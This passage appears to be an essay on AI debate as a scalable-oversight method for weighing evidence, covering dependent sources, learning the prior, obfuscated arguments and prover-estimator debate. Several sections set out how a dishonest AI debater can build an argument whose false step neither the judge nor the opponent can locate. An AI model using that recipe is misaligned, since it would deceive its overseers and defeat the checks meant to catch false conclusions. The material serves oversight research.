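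A cluster thinker may even tell an opponent "I see no problem with your reasoning" and still give the argument little weight. A cluster thinker would change their mind because of robustness, roughly the odds that a view would stay the same after more information and thought. Karnofsky explains that an argument isn't robust just because it has no apparent flaws. But a debate establishes only that Bob could not find a flaw.

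Cluster thinkers may also be bad at defending their views. Karnofsky has noticed that intelligent cluster thinkers, when asked why they believe something, sometimes give a single unconvincing reason. He suspects that the belief really depends on many reasons that are hard to put into words. If Alice gave such a reason, Bob would refute it and win, even if her conclusion was sound.

Karnofsky still sees a use for sequence thinking, because it makes assumptions explicit so that other people can criticise them. GiveWell uses it a great deal when investigating a topic, and uses cluster thinking mainly for the final choice. A judge could similarly use debate to test the parts of a synthesis and then weigh the surviving parts without it, but debate was supposed to make that final weighing unnecessary.

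Karnofsky also notes an overlap with the ideas of Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell employee who by 2013 had come to prefer relying on many weak arguments over one relatively strong one, provided the weak ones were largely independent. Suppose that six arguments support a claim and each has an even chance of being worthless. If they fail independently, the chance that all six are worthless is 1 in 64. That chance is higher if the arguments can fail for the same reason. For example, every argument for investing in a booming industry may fail at once if the boom is a bubble.

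### Stories in court

Legal scholars disagree in a similar way about how courts should treat evidence. Suppose a neighbour saw the accused near a burgled house, the police found a crowbar in his car, and he sold jewellery the next day. An atomist would assess each item separately and then combine the assessments, while a holist would ask which complete account of that night makes the most sense. If the accused turns out to be a jeweller, the sale loses nearly all its value as evidence, although nothing about the sale itself has changed.

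The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that in practice jurors judge the evidence as a whole. In their story model, jurors arrange the evidence into a story, learn what verdicts are available and choose the one that fits the story best. In one of their experiments, mock jurors received the same evidence in different orders. They were more likely to convict when the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events and the defence's was presented witness by witness than when the two arrangements were swapped.

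This supports the holists' account of how people judge, but it is also a good reason to be wary of judging that way, because the order of the testimony has no bearing on guilt. A judge who compares two complete accounts of a literature may prefer the one that is better told.

As atomists can point out, the chain rule already allows for interactions between items, but accounting for all of them soon requires more probabilities than anyone could estimate. With ten items that could each have turned out one of two ways, a complete description needs 1,023 probabilities on the assumption of guilt and another 1,023 on the assumption of innocence. With 200 items, each of those counts has 61 digits. Atomists therefore have to assume that most items don't affect one another, and the judge has to trust that they chose the right interactions to ignore.

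### When one argument out of many fails

In the example of ten papers from ten independent datasets, the judge ended up 85% confident. Suppose Bob shows that one of the papers is worthless. The other nine still have a combined ratio of 38, so the judge should be 79% confident. Bob has won the only exchange the judge saw, but the conclusion has hardly changed. If he had shown that all ten papers used the same dataset, the judge's confidence should have dropped to 13%.

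If one exposed flaw is enough to lose, Alice loses in both cases. Irving and colleagues expect that some judges will find this rule unintuitive. In their example, a debater makes one emotionally convincing point and one less convincing point, and the opponent shows that the less convincing one was misleading. The judge may be tempted to keep believing the emotional one, and would often be right to when the evidence is cumulative.

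Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* treats debate as a search for "defeaters", explanations of why a proposal or an argument is bad. In one example, an AI advises someone to spend $100 on a kitten. A second AI objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and the first replies that a friend would take the kitten. Demski supposes that counterarguments either work or don't, "in binary fashion", though a fallible judge will find some more convincing than others. That assumption is reasonable in the kitten example, but a good objection may only lower a claim's probability from 85% to 79%, without defeating the claim.

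Barnes and colleagues, who ran practice debates at OpenAI, chose to avoid this kind of weighing. They wanted each debate to depend on one very small claim, because they thought this would scale better than asking judges to compare the overall strength of two large arguments. For one question about slinkies (toy springs), videos clearly showed what a slinky does, but nobody on the team could find a compelling explanation of why. They decided to avoid such questions because they didn't expect debate to work when a debater's only reason is empirical evidence.

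A year later, in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano distinguished two broad ways of knowing something: step-by-step reasoning, and learning from data, which includes Bayesian updating. They said debate focuses on step-by-step reasoning. An evidence synthesis involves both, because the arithmetic of a meta-analysis is step-by-step reasoning, while an expert's sense of which literatures to trust comes mostly from experience.

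### What stated confidence can and can't fix

Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, which solves part of the problem. This protects an honest Alice whose case consists of many weak but independent sources, because Bob can win only by showing that she overstated her confidence in one of them.

Checking each source separately doesn't help when the sources overlap. If all ten papers use one dataset, Alice can truthfully say that each has a ratio of 1.5 when taken alone. Her only false claim is that she can multiply the ratios, so Bob needs a way to attack the combination.

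Barnes and Christiano supply one. They noticed that a dishonest debater could make several true claims that were misleading together, leaving the honest debater no false claim to choose. So they added another question to every round: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" Bob can accept all ten of Alice's claims, choose this question and argue that the papers share a dataset. The debate then continues on that point, and the judge might only have to open two papers at a time and see that they describe the same patients.

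This works if Bob has a short reason why the claims don't add up to the conclusion. But if his reason is that dozens of small overlaps, none of them important alone, make the literature less convincing than it looks, the joint question is the same as the original one, and the judge has to decide how strongly all the sources together support the claim.

### Putting the dependence into the weights

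Optimists have a better answer, based on the chain rule. They say debaters should give each source's weight conditional on the sources before it, instead of its weight alone. These conditional weights are the logarithms of the chain rule's terms, so they add up to the total weight of evidence even when the sources depend on each other. If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of her conditional weights must be wrong, and Bob can find it by repeatedly splitting the sum in half.

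Barnes and Christiano's rules include a version of this idea. When one debater asks a series of questions, both debaters must answer each one on the assumption that the asker's earlier answers are true. Barnes and Christiano had a different case in mind, in which the honest debater knows that claims A and B can't both be true but doesn't know which is false. Giving each claim a 50% probability would wrongly suggest a 25% chance that both are true. Under the rule, the honest debater can give A 50%, then B 0% on the assumption that A is true.

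The same rule works for the ten papers. Alice gives the second paper a ratio of 1.5, Bob gives it 1 because the judge has already seen the first, and the judge reads both papers. This takes twice as long as reading one, but still very little time.

It works less well for the 200 studies with the shared questionnaire. This is how much each adds on average, compared with the first:

| Position in the list | Average weight added |
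|---|---|
| 1st | 1 |
| 2nd | 0.90 |
| 20th | 0.26 |
| 100th | 0.03 |
| 200th | 0.008 |

If Alice gives every study a weight of 1, she overstates the weight of the last one, study 200, more than a hundredfold. Bob can challenge that weight and narrow the debate to a single leaf, but the judge can't settle the dispute by reading study 200 alone. The disputed claim is about what study 200 adds to the other 199, so the judge would need to consider the whole literature.

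Bob can help the judge if he can say what the studies have in common. The judge can then check whether a few of them used the questionnaire, and look for evidence that it is biased. If Bob can't name a common cause, the judge has no obvious place to start checking.

### Rewarding honest numbers

Debaters who state probabilities also need a reason to state them truthfully. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim with a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever assigned the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

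They use a proper scoring rule instead, under which debaters get the best average score by stating what they really believe. With a logarithmic rule, each debater's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what turned out to be true. In the example, using natural logarithms, the dishonest debater scores about 0.02 more than the honest one when the claim is true and about 5.3 less when it is false. On average, the honest debater scores about 0.09 more. Developers then train the debaters to maximise their average score rather than their chance of winning.

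For this to work, somebody has to find out whether the claim is true. That is easy with a claim such as "this trial had more than 500 patients", but no later event reveals how much study 200 adds to the other 199. The judge can only compare the debaters' numbers with their own estimate, and a judge who could make a good estimate wouldn't have needed the debate.

The judge can, however, score predictions of what study 200 found. Before anyone opens the study, each debater assigns a probability to each possible result. A debater who understands how the studies depend on each other should predict better.

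### Agreeing on a model first

Paul Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, builds a whole method around predictions of this kind. The aim is to make forecasts from a dataset far too large for a person to study. Instead of asking people to absorb it all, Christiano gives them a few pages of background material, $Z$, which might contain explicit models, assumptions about the world and estimates of important quantities. People then do two separate jobs. They judge how plausible $Z$ is, and they say how probable each observation $y$ would be in a situation $x$ if $Z$ were true. The best $Z$ is the one that maximises

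$$\log \text{Prior}(Z)+\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x,Z).$$

In practice, an AI model would learn to imitate the human predictions, so people wouldn't have to make all of them. A person "never has to reason about more than one datapoint at a time", which is the important feature for a synthesis. The model $Z$ already describes whatever the observations have in common, so each observation contributes separately to the sum.

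For the 200 studies, the debaters might propose three models.

- The drug raises scores by 0.2, and the questionnaire is accurate.
- The drug does nothing, and the questionnaire exaggerates every result by 0.2.
- The drug does nothing, and the questionnaire is accurate.

Within each model, the studies' remaining errors are independent, so their scores can be added and Bob can challenge a wrong total by halving. If the results average 0.2, they favour either of the first two models over the third by the same factor of 55 as before. They don't favour the first over the second, because those two models make identical predictions, and another thousand studies with the same questionnaire wouldn't change that.

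So the judge has to decide which is more plausible, that the drug works or that the questionnaire is biased. Christiano notes that people may find it easier to compare two models than to give either one a probability. One good study that tested the questionnaire against a more reliable measure could settle the matter. When this happens, learning the prior does what the optimists want, because it turns a dispute about the joint weight of 200 sources into a dispute about one fact.

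But one of the debaters has to propose the second model. Otherwise, the judge will see that the data strongly favour an effective drug and accept that conclusion. Bob has an incentive to look for rival models, but he may not know enough about the field to find the right one.

Agreeing on a standard method doesn't remove the choice of model. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues in *Is meta-analysis the platinum standard of evidence?* (2011) that meta-analysis leaves too much to the people who carry it out. They decide which studies to include, which outcomes to compare and how to allow for differences in quality, and different teams have reached contradictory conclusions about the same question. If Stegenga is right, a standard method helps Alice and Bob state their disagreement more precisely, but the judge still has to choose between their procedures.

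The method also becomes much harder when a short model is inadequate. Some studies in a literature might share a laboratory, others a funder and others some software, with plenty of overlap between the groups. A model that captured all this would be long, and the judge would have to assess its plausibility as a whole. Christiano considers models the size of a library, and suggests that two AI systems could debate both how plausible such a model is and what it implies about each observation. The judge would read only the passages the debaters cite. But the model's plausibility depends on how its parts fit together, so the objection to weighing sources one at a time also applies to its passages.

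In 2020, Christiano was "very excited" about the approach and thought it might overcome one of the largest remaining conceptual obstacles to debate and amplification. Christiano was less optimistic in later comments on the same post. To compete with ordinary machine learning, $Z$ would have to hold about as much as a neural network learns from the data, and it might closely resemble the network's weights. Christiano called this "really hard" and perhaps only a reframing of the original problem.

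## The case that the honest side cannot find the faulty branch

Halving a dispute works only if Bob knows which half is wrong. In the debate about 1,024 studies he always knew, because he had read them all. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate. The optimists are still right that a false conclusion has a false claim somewhere beneath it, but if Bob can't find that claim, the judge will probably open a sound leaf and side with Alice.

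### What makes an argument obfuscated

In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, and three other things are true:

- A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that checking steps at random, or in any other simple order, is unlikely to turn up a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so Bob can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

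An honest argument can look just like a dishonest one whose faulty step the honest side can't find. Suppose Alice is right, but her argument is long and every step has to hold. A dishonest Bob can claim that one of the steps is wrong and that he can't tell which. Any step the judge examines is always sound if Alice is honest and almost always sound if she isn't.

The judge could still tell the two apart if the honest debater could show that any flaw would have been found by now. For example, if Alice's proof fills half a page, Bob's failure to find a mistake in it counts in her favour. So Barnes and Christiano add a last condition, that the honest debater can't convince the judge that any flaw would have been found.

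They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes. A computer can quickly prove that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. Alice says that it has no factors. She picks a number X and claims that no factor is smaller than X and that no factor is larger, choosing X so that both claims look equally likely to be false. Bob has run a primality test and can prove that the test is reliable, so he knows that at least one of her claims is wrong. But if he could always say which, he could factor the number. Alice says that Bob's proof also contains a mistake, but that she can't find it.

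Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because Bob could explain to the judge that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. They worry about subjects where the honest and dishonest arguments are equally long and messy.

### How to build one

In their recipe, Alice starts with an answer she has to defend. She picks a related subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. The subclaim has to be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it would help her prove her answer. It also has to sound like something an honest debater would say. She then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer, and defends both claims the same way. Each repetition either leaves her defending something true or gives her another false assumption to argue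 from.

A version in formal logic shows how well this hides the error. Let $F$ be the false claim that Alice has to defend, and let $A$ be some statement with an even chance of being true. She claims:

- (1) $A$
- (2) $A \Rightarrow F$, meaning "if $A$, then $F$"

An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since $F$ is false, claim 2 is false if $A$ is true, and claim 1 is false if it isn't. Alice then supports each claim with two more, using new statements $B$ and $C$ that also have an even chance of being true:

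- (1.1) $B \Rightarrow A$
- (1.2) $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$
- (2.1) $C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$
- (2.2) $(C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)) \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$

Claims 1.1 and 1.2 together prove claim 1, and claims 2.1 and 2.2 together prove claim 2, so Bob can't object to the structure of the argument. Exactly one of these four subclaims is false.

| What is actually the case | The only false claim |
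|---|---|
| $A$ false, $B$ true | 1.1 |
| $A$ false, $B$ false | 1.2 |
| $A$ true, $C$ true | 2.1 |
| $A$ true, $C$ false | 2.2 |

If the three statements are independent, each row has a probability of one in four. Alice can keep splitting for as long as she likes. After ten levels there are 1,024 leaves, one of which is false, and Bob has about a 0.1% chance of picking it. He could do better by finding out whether $A$ is true, so Alice needs statements that neither debater can settle.

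### Icebergs, pipes and a ball on a string

The evidence that people can do this in ordinary language comes from the practice debates at OpenAI. Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The debaters understood the physics and the judges didn't. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate.

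The team struggled to find good judges. Workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk tended to rush, and those from Positly, a similar site, were often inattentive. The team then wrote a screening test to select careful readers who weren't physicists. To pass, people had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. But better judges weren't enough, since early free-form debates had been unreliable even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. New rules dealt with much of the evasion and ambiguity, but not with arguments too large for either debater to understand.

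Barnes ran into this case while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. Without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure that this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

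Barnes and Christiano later wrote out dishonest argument trees for puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They found no easy way to locate the flaws without reading every node, and at the early branches they couldn't tell which half of the tree contained the mistake. One reader noticed that in the ball puzzle, the honest debater had spread doubt evenly over the parts of the argument, which is what someone would do if they knew only that the conclusion was false.

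The honest trees were also large. Two of them had about 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree written out. At the leaves, the debaters barely disagreed. In the widest gap, one gave a claim a probability of almost 100% and the other gave it 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

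Small differences at the leaves matter because the probabilities multiply. If an argument needs 30 independent steps and each has a 96% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 29% chance of being right. At 99% per step, the chance is 74%. A judge who can't tell 96% from 99% at each step therefore can't tell whether the whole argument probably fails or probably holds.

This evidence is only suggestive. Barnes said on AXRP that the team had come up with a number of these arguments and looked them over, but had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. The team also did not systematically show the trees to other physicists, who might have found the flaws. It chose the puzzles partly because they confuse people, so they may exaggerate the problem.

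### Which arguments a judge can still trust

A judge could reject obfuscated arguments if they had some distinctive feature. Barnes and Christiano considered two candidates. An obfuscated argument usually isn't the debater's actual reason for the belief, but honest debaters also have to construct new arguments for a judge who lacks their intuitions. Obfuscated arguments are also long and depend on every step, but the same is true of many honest arguments.

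A reader suggested that Bob should start a debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. Someone replied under the post that this was the obvious next step, but that Bob's reasons might be hard to defend. He might have solved enough physics problems to sense that Alice's approach will get messy, but have no better argument than that. Barnes gave a similar example on AXRP. In mechanics, Barnes might find an argument fishy because arguments about energy tend to be simpler than arguments about forces, but would have no idea what to expect of an argument about quantum physics.

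Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument must either be small enough for such a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

Li and colleagues have since proved a limit that supports this conclusion. Suppose that an argument has $n$ different leaves, all of which must be true, and that the only way to learn about a leaf is to ask for a human judgement on it. Suppose also that an honest Bob works with the judge and both can see the whole tree. If they check $m$ leaves in total, there can be a dishonest argument for which their chance of rejection is at most $m/n$ higher than for an honest one. With 100 checks and 1,024 leaves, that difference is at most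 about ten percentage points. Bob's own checks count towards the 100, so the limit applies only when he can't feasibly go through the leaves himself.

### The same problem in amplification

Iterated amplification builds an answer from a model's answers to subquestions. It has no dishonest debater, but it can fail in a similar way. According to a comment under Barnes and Christiano's post, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is breaking a question into subquestions that include some the model can't answer.

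Suppose somebody wants to know whether RSA-2048 has any factors, so they split the possible range into a thousand intervals and ask the model whether each one contains a factor. The model's best guess is always no, and at least 998 of the guesses are right. Together, though, they imply that the number has no factors, which is false. Asking for a primality test instead would have given the right answer. But, as the comment explains, nobody can always tell a good split from a bad one without unpacking the whole tree, which amplification was meant to make unnecessary.

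### A review with one bad judgement

Barnes and Christiano studied physics puzzles, so applying their result to evidence synthesis is an extrapolation. Suppose that 40 trials seem to show that a supplement prevents relapses of depression, and that in fact it does nothing. Both debaters are confident that it does nothing, because they have learned from many other literatures that results with this pattern seldom last. They can't turn that knowledge into an argument the judge could check. Alice defends the supplement with two claims:

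1. Patients who dropped out of the trials did about as well as those who stayed.
2. If they did, the supplement works.

Something other than the supplement must have produced the favourable results. If it was the loss of patients who were doing badly, claim 1 is false; otherwise, claim 2 is false. Bob thinks the two possibilities are about equally likely.

Alice backs the first claim with her judgement that patients left for reasons unrelated to their mood, and the second with her judgement that patients couldn't guess which pill they were taking. Later rounds add more judgements, such as whether two questionnaires measure the same thing, or whether a mechanism found in mice works in people at this dose. After five rounds she has 32 claims, one of which is false, and Bob can only say that each has about a 3% chance of being the false one. The judge picks a claim, reads the trials it depends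 on, and probably finds that Alice's judgement is sound.

Now suppose the supplement does work and all 32 claims are true. A dishonest Bob could say each has a 3% chance of being false, and the debate would look the same to the judge.

Checking all 32 claims at two hours each would take the judge 64 hours, which is long but feasible. But a judge who wrongly rejects 5% of true claims will reject one or two of the 32 on average even when all of them are true, so a couple of rejections wouldn't show that the review is wrong. Even 5% may be optimistic, given how often trained reviewers disagree about risk of bias. The judge's own error rate can therefore hide a faulty claim even in a small argument, whereas in the physics trees the error was hard to find mainly because the argument was so large.

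This can happen even if Alice is honest. A research agent that gives each of the 32 questions to a separate sub-agent could collect 31 good answers and one bad one, then recommend the supplement in good faith.

### Facts and judgements

Defenders of debate can reply that a team of AI agents can read every paper in a corpus of a thousand, whereas no computer could try every possible factor of RSA-2048. Suppose Alice has extracted 50 figures from each paper and falsified one figure in total. Checking a single figure at random would have a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding it, but Bob can compare every figure with its source and then show the judge the false one.

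This reply works whenever a source settles the claim, such as how many patients a trial had or when it measured the outcome. In the caffeine review, Bob can look up whether a study measured exam results after at least six weeks. But he may not be able to tell from rereading a study whether a methodological flaw distorted its result.

Judgements of relevance and mechanism often have the same problem. Whether a trial of hospital patients applies to people living at home depends on differences between the two groups that the trial may never have measured. Whether an effect in mice carries over to people may depend on biology that nobody has worked out. Alice can use questions like these as the unsettled statements her construction needs. So obfuscation is a weak objection to using debate to check the facts in a synthesis and a much stronger one to using it to check the judgements, though Barnes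 and Christiano don't discuss this.

Giving Bob more computing power could help separate these cases. A comment under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that mild obfuscation is common in tasks such as finding the best option, where Alice offers the best answer she has found but knows that more work might turn up a better one. Bob can often win by doing that work, so developers could check whether the answer changes when one side gets more resources. In a synthesis, extra resources should expose a wrong figure but wouldn't help with a question that no amount of reading can answer.

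Doubly-efficient debate helps only with claims that people would reject, because it treats their verdicts as correct. If they would accept all 32 claims about the supplement, Bob has no claim to attack, and the judge approves the supplement even though it is useless.

### Writing the whole argument out

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post asked why both debaters couldn't write out their full arguments, in terms the judge understands, before the debate begins. Bob could then quote any unsupported sentence from Alice's document, and she would have to point to the support. The reply was that this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice. But it takes time proportional to the argument's length, and the original hope was that debate could settle arguments far too long for anyone to write out.

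In complexity theory, this is the difference between PSPACE and MA, the class of problems where one side can write down a proof that an efficient checker, who may make random choices, can verify. Barnes and Christiano think debaters with realistic computing power can reach only MA. They also note that developers who have the resources to check every step don't need a complicated debate. Both debaters can instead write out their entire proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human checker can read them.

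In a thousand-source review, writing out the reasons behind each judgement takes the most work. If Bob learned to distrust results like the supplement's from 500 other reviews of 100 studies each, he would have to go back through those 50,000 studies to justify a single sentence about a literature of 40 trials.

A debater may not be able to defend a rule of thumb it learned in training. Barnes explained on AXRP that it could in principle do so by stating how well the rule worked on each half of the training data and letting the opponent challenge either figure. In practice, a model wouldn't have a record of how well the rule did on each example. Human experts have a similar difficulty. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident in far more cases than they could support, in a reasonable time, with a written argument that a layperson could check.

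### Testing a debater on planted problems

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores another solution, making Alice show that she can solve the kind of problem her argument depends on. Suppose she has divided the possible factors of a large number into intervals and claims to know that none of them contains a factor. Bob multiplies two primes of his choice and asks a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate about the factors of the product. If the copy fails, Bob can move the debate to his own number, whose factors he knows. If it succeeds, he has to go back to Alice's original argument and choose a step to attack.

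For this to work, Bob must be able to make problems whose answers only he knows, and Alice's copy must be unable to distinguish them from the real ones. Bob can't always make such problems. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output. If a puzzle asks for an input that produces a rare, fixed kind of output, Bob can't make an example with a known answer without solving the puzzle himself. But if he can choose the target, he can pick an input, compute its output and ask Alice to find an input that gives the same output.

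The post also considers allowing only kinds of problem for which Bob could always plant an answer, but finds that the obvious rule could require an honest Alice to solve problems that are too hard for her. For example, she might be able to find the shortest route through a network but have to find the longest one that visits no point twice, which is far harder.

A commenter raised a simpler objection, that Alice's copy could answer "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against her only if Bob's problems were about as hard as the real ones, with the concession that "we don't know how to make this particular protocol go through" because nobody had found a useful way to define that similarity.

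In an evidence synthesis, Bob could easily plant a false figure in a paper and see whether Alice's copy notices. Testing her judgement would be harder. He might take an old literature that looked convincing until a large trial overturned it, show her copy only the earlier studies, and ask whether the patients who dropped out had distorted the results. This use of the proposal is speculative and has weaknesses. The copy might remember the large trial's result, and the judge would have to decide whether the old literature resembles the new one closely enough, which is another judgement of relevance.

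*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals with obfuscation differently, by rejecting arguments that are too sensitive to small errors, even though some are true.

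## The case that it works when the conclusion survives small errors

Bob loses an obfuscated debate because he has to name the faulty branch and can't. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in June 2025, removes this requirement. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses which subclaim to examine next. To score, she has to show that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, which she can't do reliably if she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

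*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares Bob's role to code review. A reviewer who can't find the bug in a long piece of code can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. Similarly, Bob can withhold belief until Alice brings enough evidence. This protects him against arguments that nobody can check, but it also lets him resist some sound ones. Alice can therefore count on winning only if her conclusion survives small errors in its support.

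### The protocol round by round

Alice and Bob debate a yes-or-no question, such as whether most studies of a drug are favourable.

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small opening reward, which is larger on average the more Bob agrees with her.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
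3. Bob gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims. This determines a probability for each subclaim, and also a new probability for the claim they support.
4. If the new probability differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses in proportion. (The protocol uses a random draw from Bob's probabilities here, but the average reward is the same.)
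5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim under debate, and they return to step 2.
6. After $d$ rounds, the judge decides whether the last claim is true. Alice gains or loses the gap between that answer and Bob's probability, depending on whether she called the direction correctly.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. Each stake is ρ times the one before, where ρ is a number that developers choose in advance to set how delicate an argument they will accept. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the stakes are:

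| Stage | What Bob's probability has to match | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Alice's answer | 1/256 |
| Round 1 | His probabilities for the first subclaims | 1/64 |
| Round 2 | His probabilities for the next subclaims | 1/16 |
| Round 3 | His probabilities for the last subclaims | 1/4 |
| Judge's check | The judge's answer | 1 |

The stakes are larger in later rounds so that debaters don't gain by lying. Suppose Alice is honest and Bob gives her true claim a low probability. If he keeps his later numbers consistent with that lie, the judge's answer at the end of the branch exposes it. If he moves back towards the truth in some round, Alice has already predicted the direction. Either way, she should win more than she lost through his earlier lies.

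The one loophole arises when tiny changes in the subclaims can overturn the claim above them. Bob can then be completely wrong about the claim while being almost right about every subclaim, so Alice gets very little reward for catching him.

### Spreading the doubt

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into $q$ subclaims that must all be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each subclaim a probability of $1-1/q$. This fits his view that the whole claim is false, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. She then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability for it is too low. If the judge checks it straight away, her average gain is

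$$\frac{q-1}{q}\cdot\frac{1}{q}-\frac{1}{q}\cdot\frac{q-1}{q}=0.$$

She usually wins a little because most of the subclaims are true, but occasionally she picks the false one and loses a lot. Betting that Bob's probability is too high also averages zero. If she splits the subclaim again in the same way, Bob's doubt about each new claim is only $1/q^2$.

Alice defends the useless supplement with 32 claims, one of them false. She reaches them by splitting each claim in two for five rounds. Bob starts by giving the supplement 0%, then gives each of her first two claims 50% and each of the next pair 75%. By the fifth round, he gives 31/32, or about 97%, to whichever claim she has reached. She wins 1/32 in 31 debates out of 32 and loses 31/32 in the other one.

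Now suppose the supplement works, all 32 claims are true, and Alice knows it. If Bob gives the same probabilities as before, she wins 1/32 every time. (With ρ = 2, which suits splitting in two, an honest Bob would have lost only 1/64.) The judge couldn't tell these two cases apart in recursive debate, but here Alice's average reward is positive when she is right and zero when she is wrong.

That difference appears only over many debates. In a single debate about the useless supplement, the judge will probably see a sound leaf and Alice will probably win her 1/32. So prover-estimator debate can train debaters, but a judge who has seen one transcript still doesn't know whether the supplement works. The paper describes the judge's payoff as imperfectly correlated with the right answer.

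Real arguments won't be as symmetrical as this one, and Bob may need more complicated probabilities. These don't have to be accurate, as long as Alice can't tell, on average, whether a set of answers came from the truth or from a random draw from Bob's probabilities. The proof constructs such probabilities by starting with every combination of answers equally likely. Whenever Alice has a test that can distinguish the two sources, the proof adjusts the probabilities to defeat it, and after a limited number of adjustments no such test remains.

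Nobody could carry out this construction, because each nudge requires knowing the right answers. It shows only that a suitable Bob exists and can run on limited computing power. Developers would have to hope that training produces him. When Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models with the protocol in *When Debate Fails*, the debaters didn't learn to reason truthfully.

### What the theorem guarantees

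The paper closes the loophole with a condition called ρ-stability. Suppose a claim has $q$ subclaims with true answers $z_1,\ldots,z_q$, and a rule $M$ combines them into an answer for the claim. Now replace the true answers with random ones, $z'_1,\ldots,z'_q$, which may depend on each other in any way. The claim is ρ-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$,

$$\text{if } P(z'_i\neq z_i)\le\varepsilon \text{ for every } i, \text{ then } P(M(z')\neq M(z))\le\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

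If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong.

The main theorem has two halves. Completeness says that an honest Alice can win when she has a stable argument and knows the correct answer to every subclaim in it. Whatever Bob does, her average payoff is at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}.$$

Soundness says that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff at or below

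$$\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is right})}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta,$$

where η is an error term that Bob can shrink by using more computing power. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, an Alice who is always right gets at least 1/256, and one who is right about three quarters of the time gets at most three quarters of that, plus η. Developers can therefore judge how well training has worked by looking at Alice's average payoff.

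Stability is required only for completeness. If Alice's argument is unstable, or depends on subclaims that nobody can answer, Bob can still stop her from gaining from a false answer, but he can also defeat a true one. The paper therefore describes stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Developers who wrongly assume that a question has a stable argument may fail to get a useful answer, but the protocol still doesn't reward false ones.

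Alice needs only one stable argument. If the studies of a drug are almost evenly divided on whether it works, a small error in counting them could change the conclusion. But she may know of a better argument, such as one based on a few large trials, and training rewards her for finding it.

### When two thirds of the studies are favourable

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* argues that conclusions drawn from many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in science or law, will usually be stable with a small ρ. In its example, the conclusion is that most studies of a drug are favourable, and two thirds of them are. A sixth of all the studies could turn out to have critical flaws without reversing the majority. The paper calculates that ρ = 4 in this case.

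The same reasoning gives ρ for any share $s$ of favourable studies above one half. To overturn the majority, at least $s-\tfrac12$ of all the studies must switch from favourable to unfavourable. The way to do this with the least doubt about any one study is to choose the ones that switch at random. Each favourable study then has a chance of

$$\varepsilon=\frac{s-\tfrac12}{s}$$

of being wrong, and the conclusion is certain to be wrong. Spreading less doubt than this can't overturn the majority every time, because the average number of wrong studies would be too small. So, ignoring rounding,

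$$\rho=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}=\frac{s}{s-\tfrac12}.$$

| Share of studies that are favourable | Share of those that must be wrong to overturn the majority | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 44% | 2.25 |
| Two thirds | 25% | 4 |
| 55% | 9% | 11 |
| 51% | 2% | 51 |

The paper's claim holds when most studies point the same way, but fails when they are almost evenly split. The number of studies hardly matters, because small errors can overturn a conclusion based on a thousand studies split 51% to 49% as easily as one based on a hundred with the same split.

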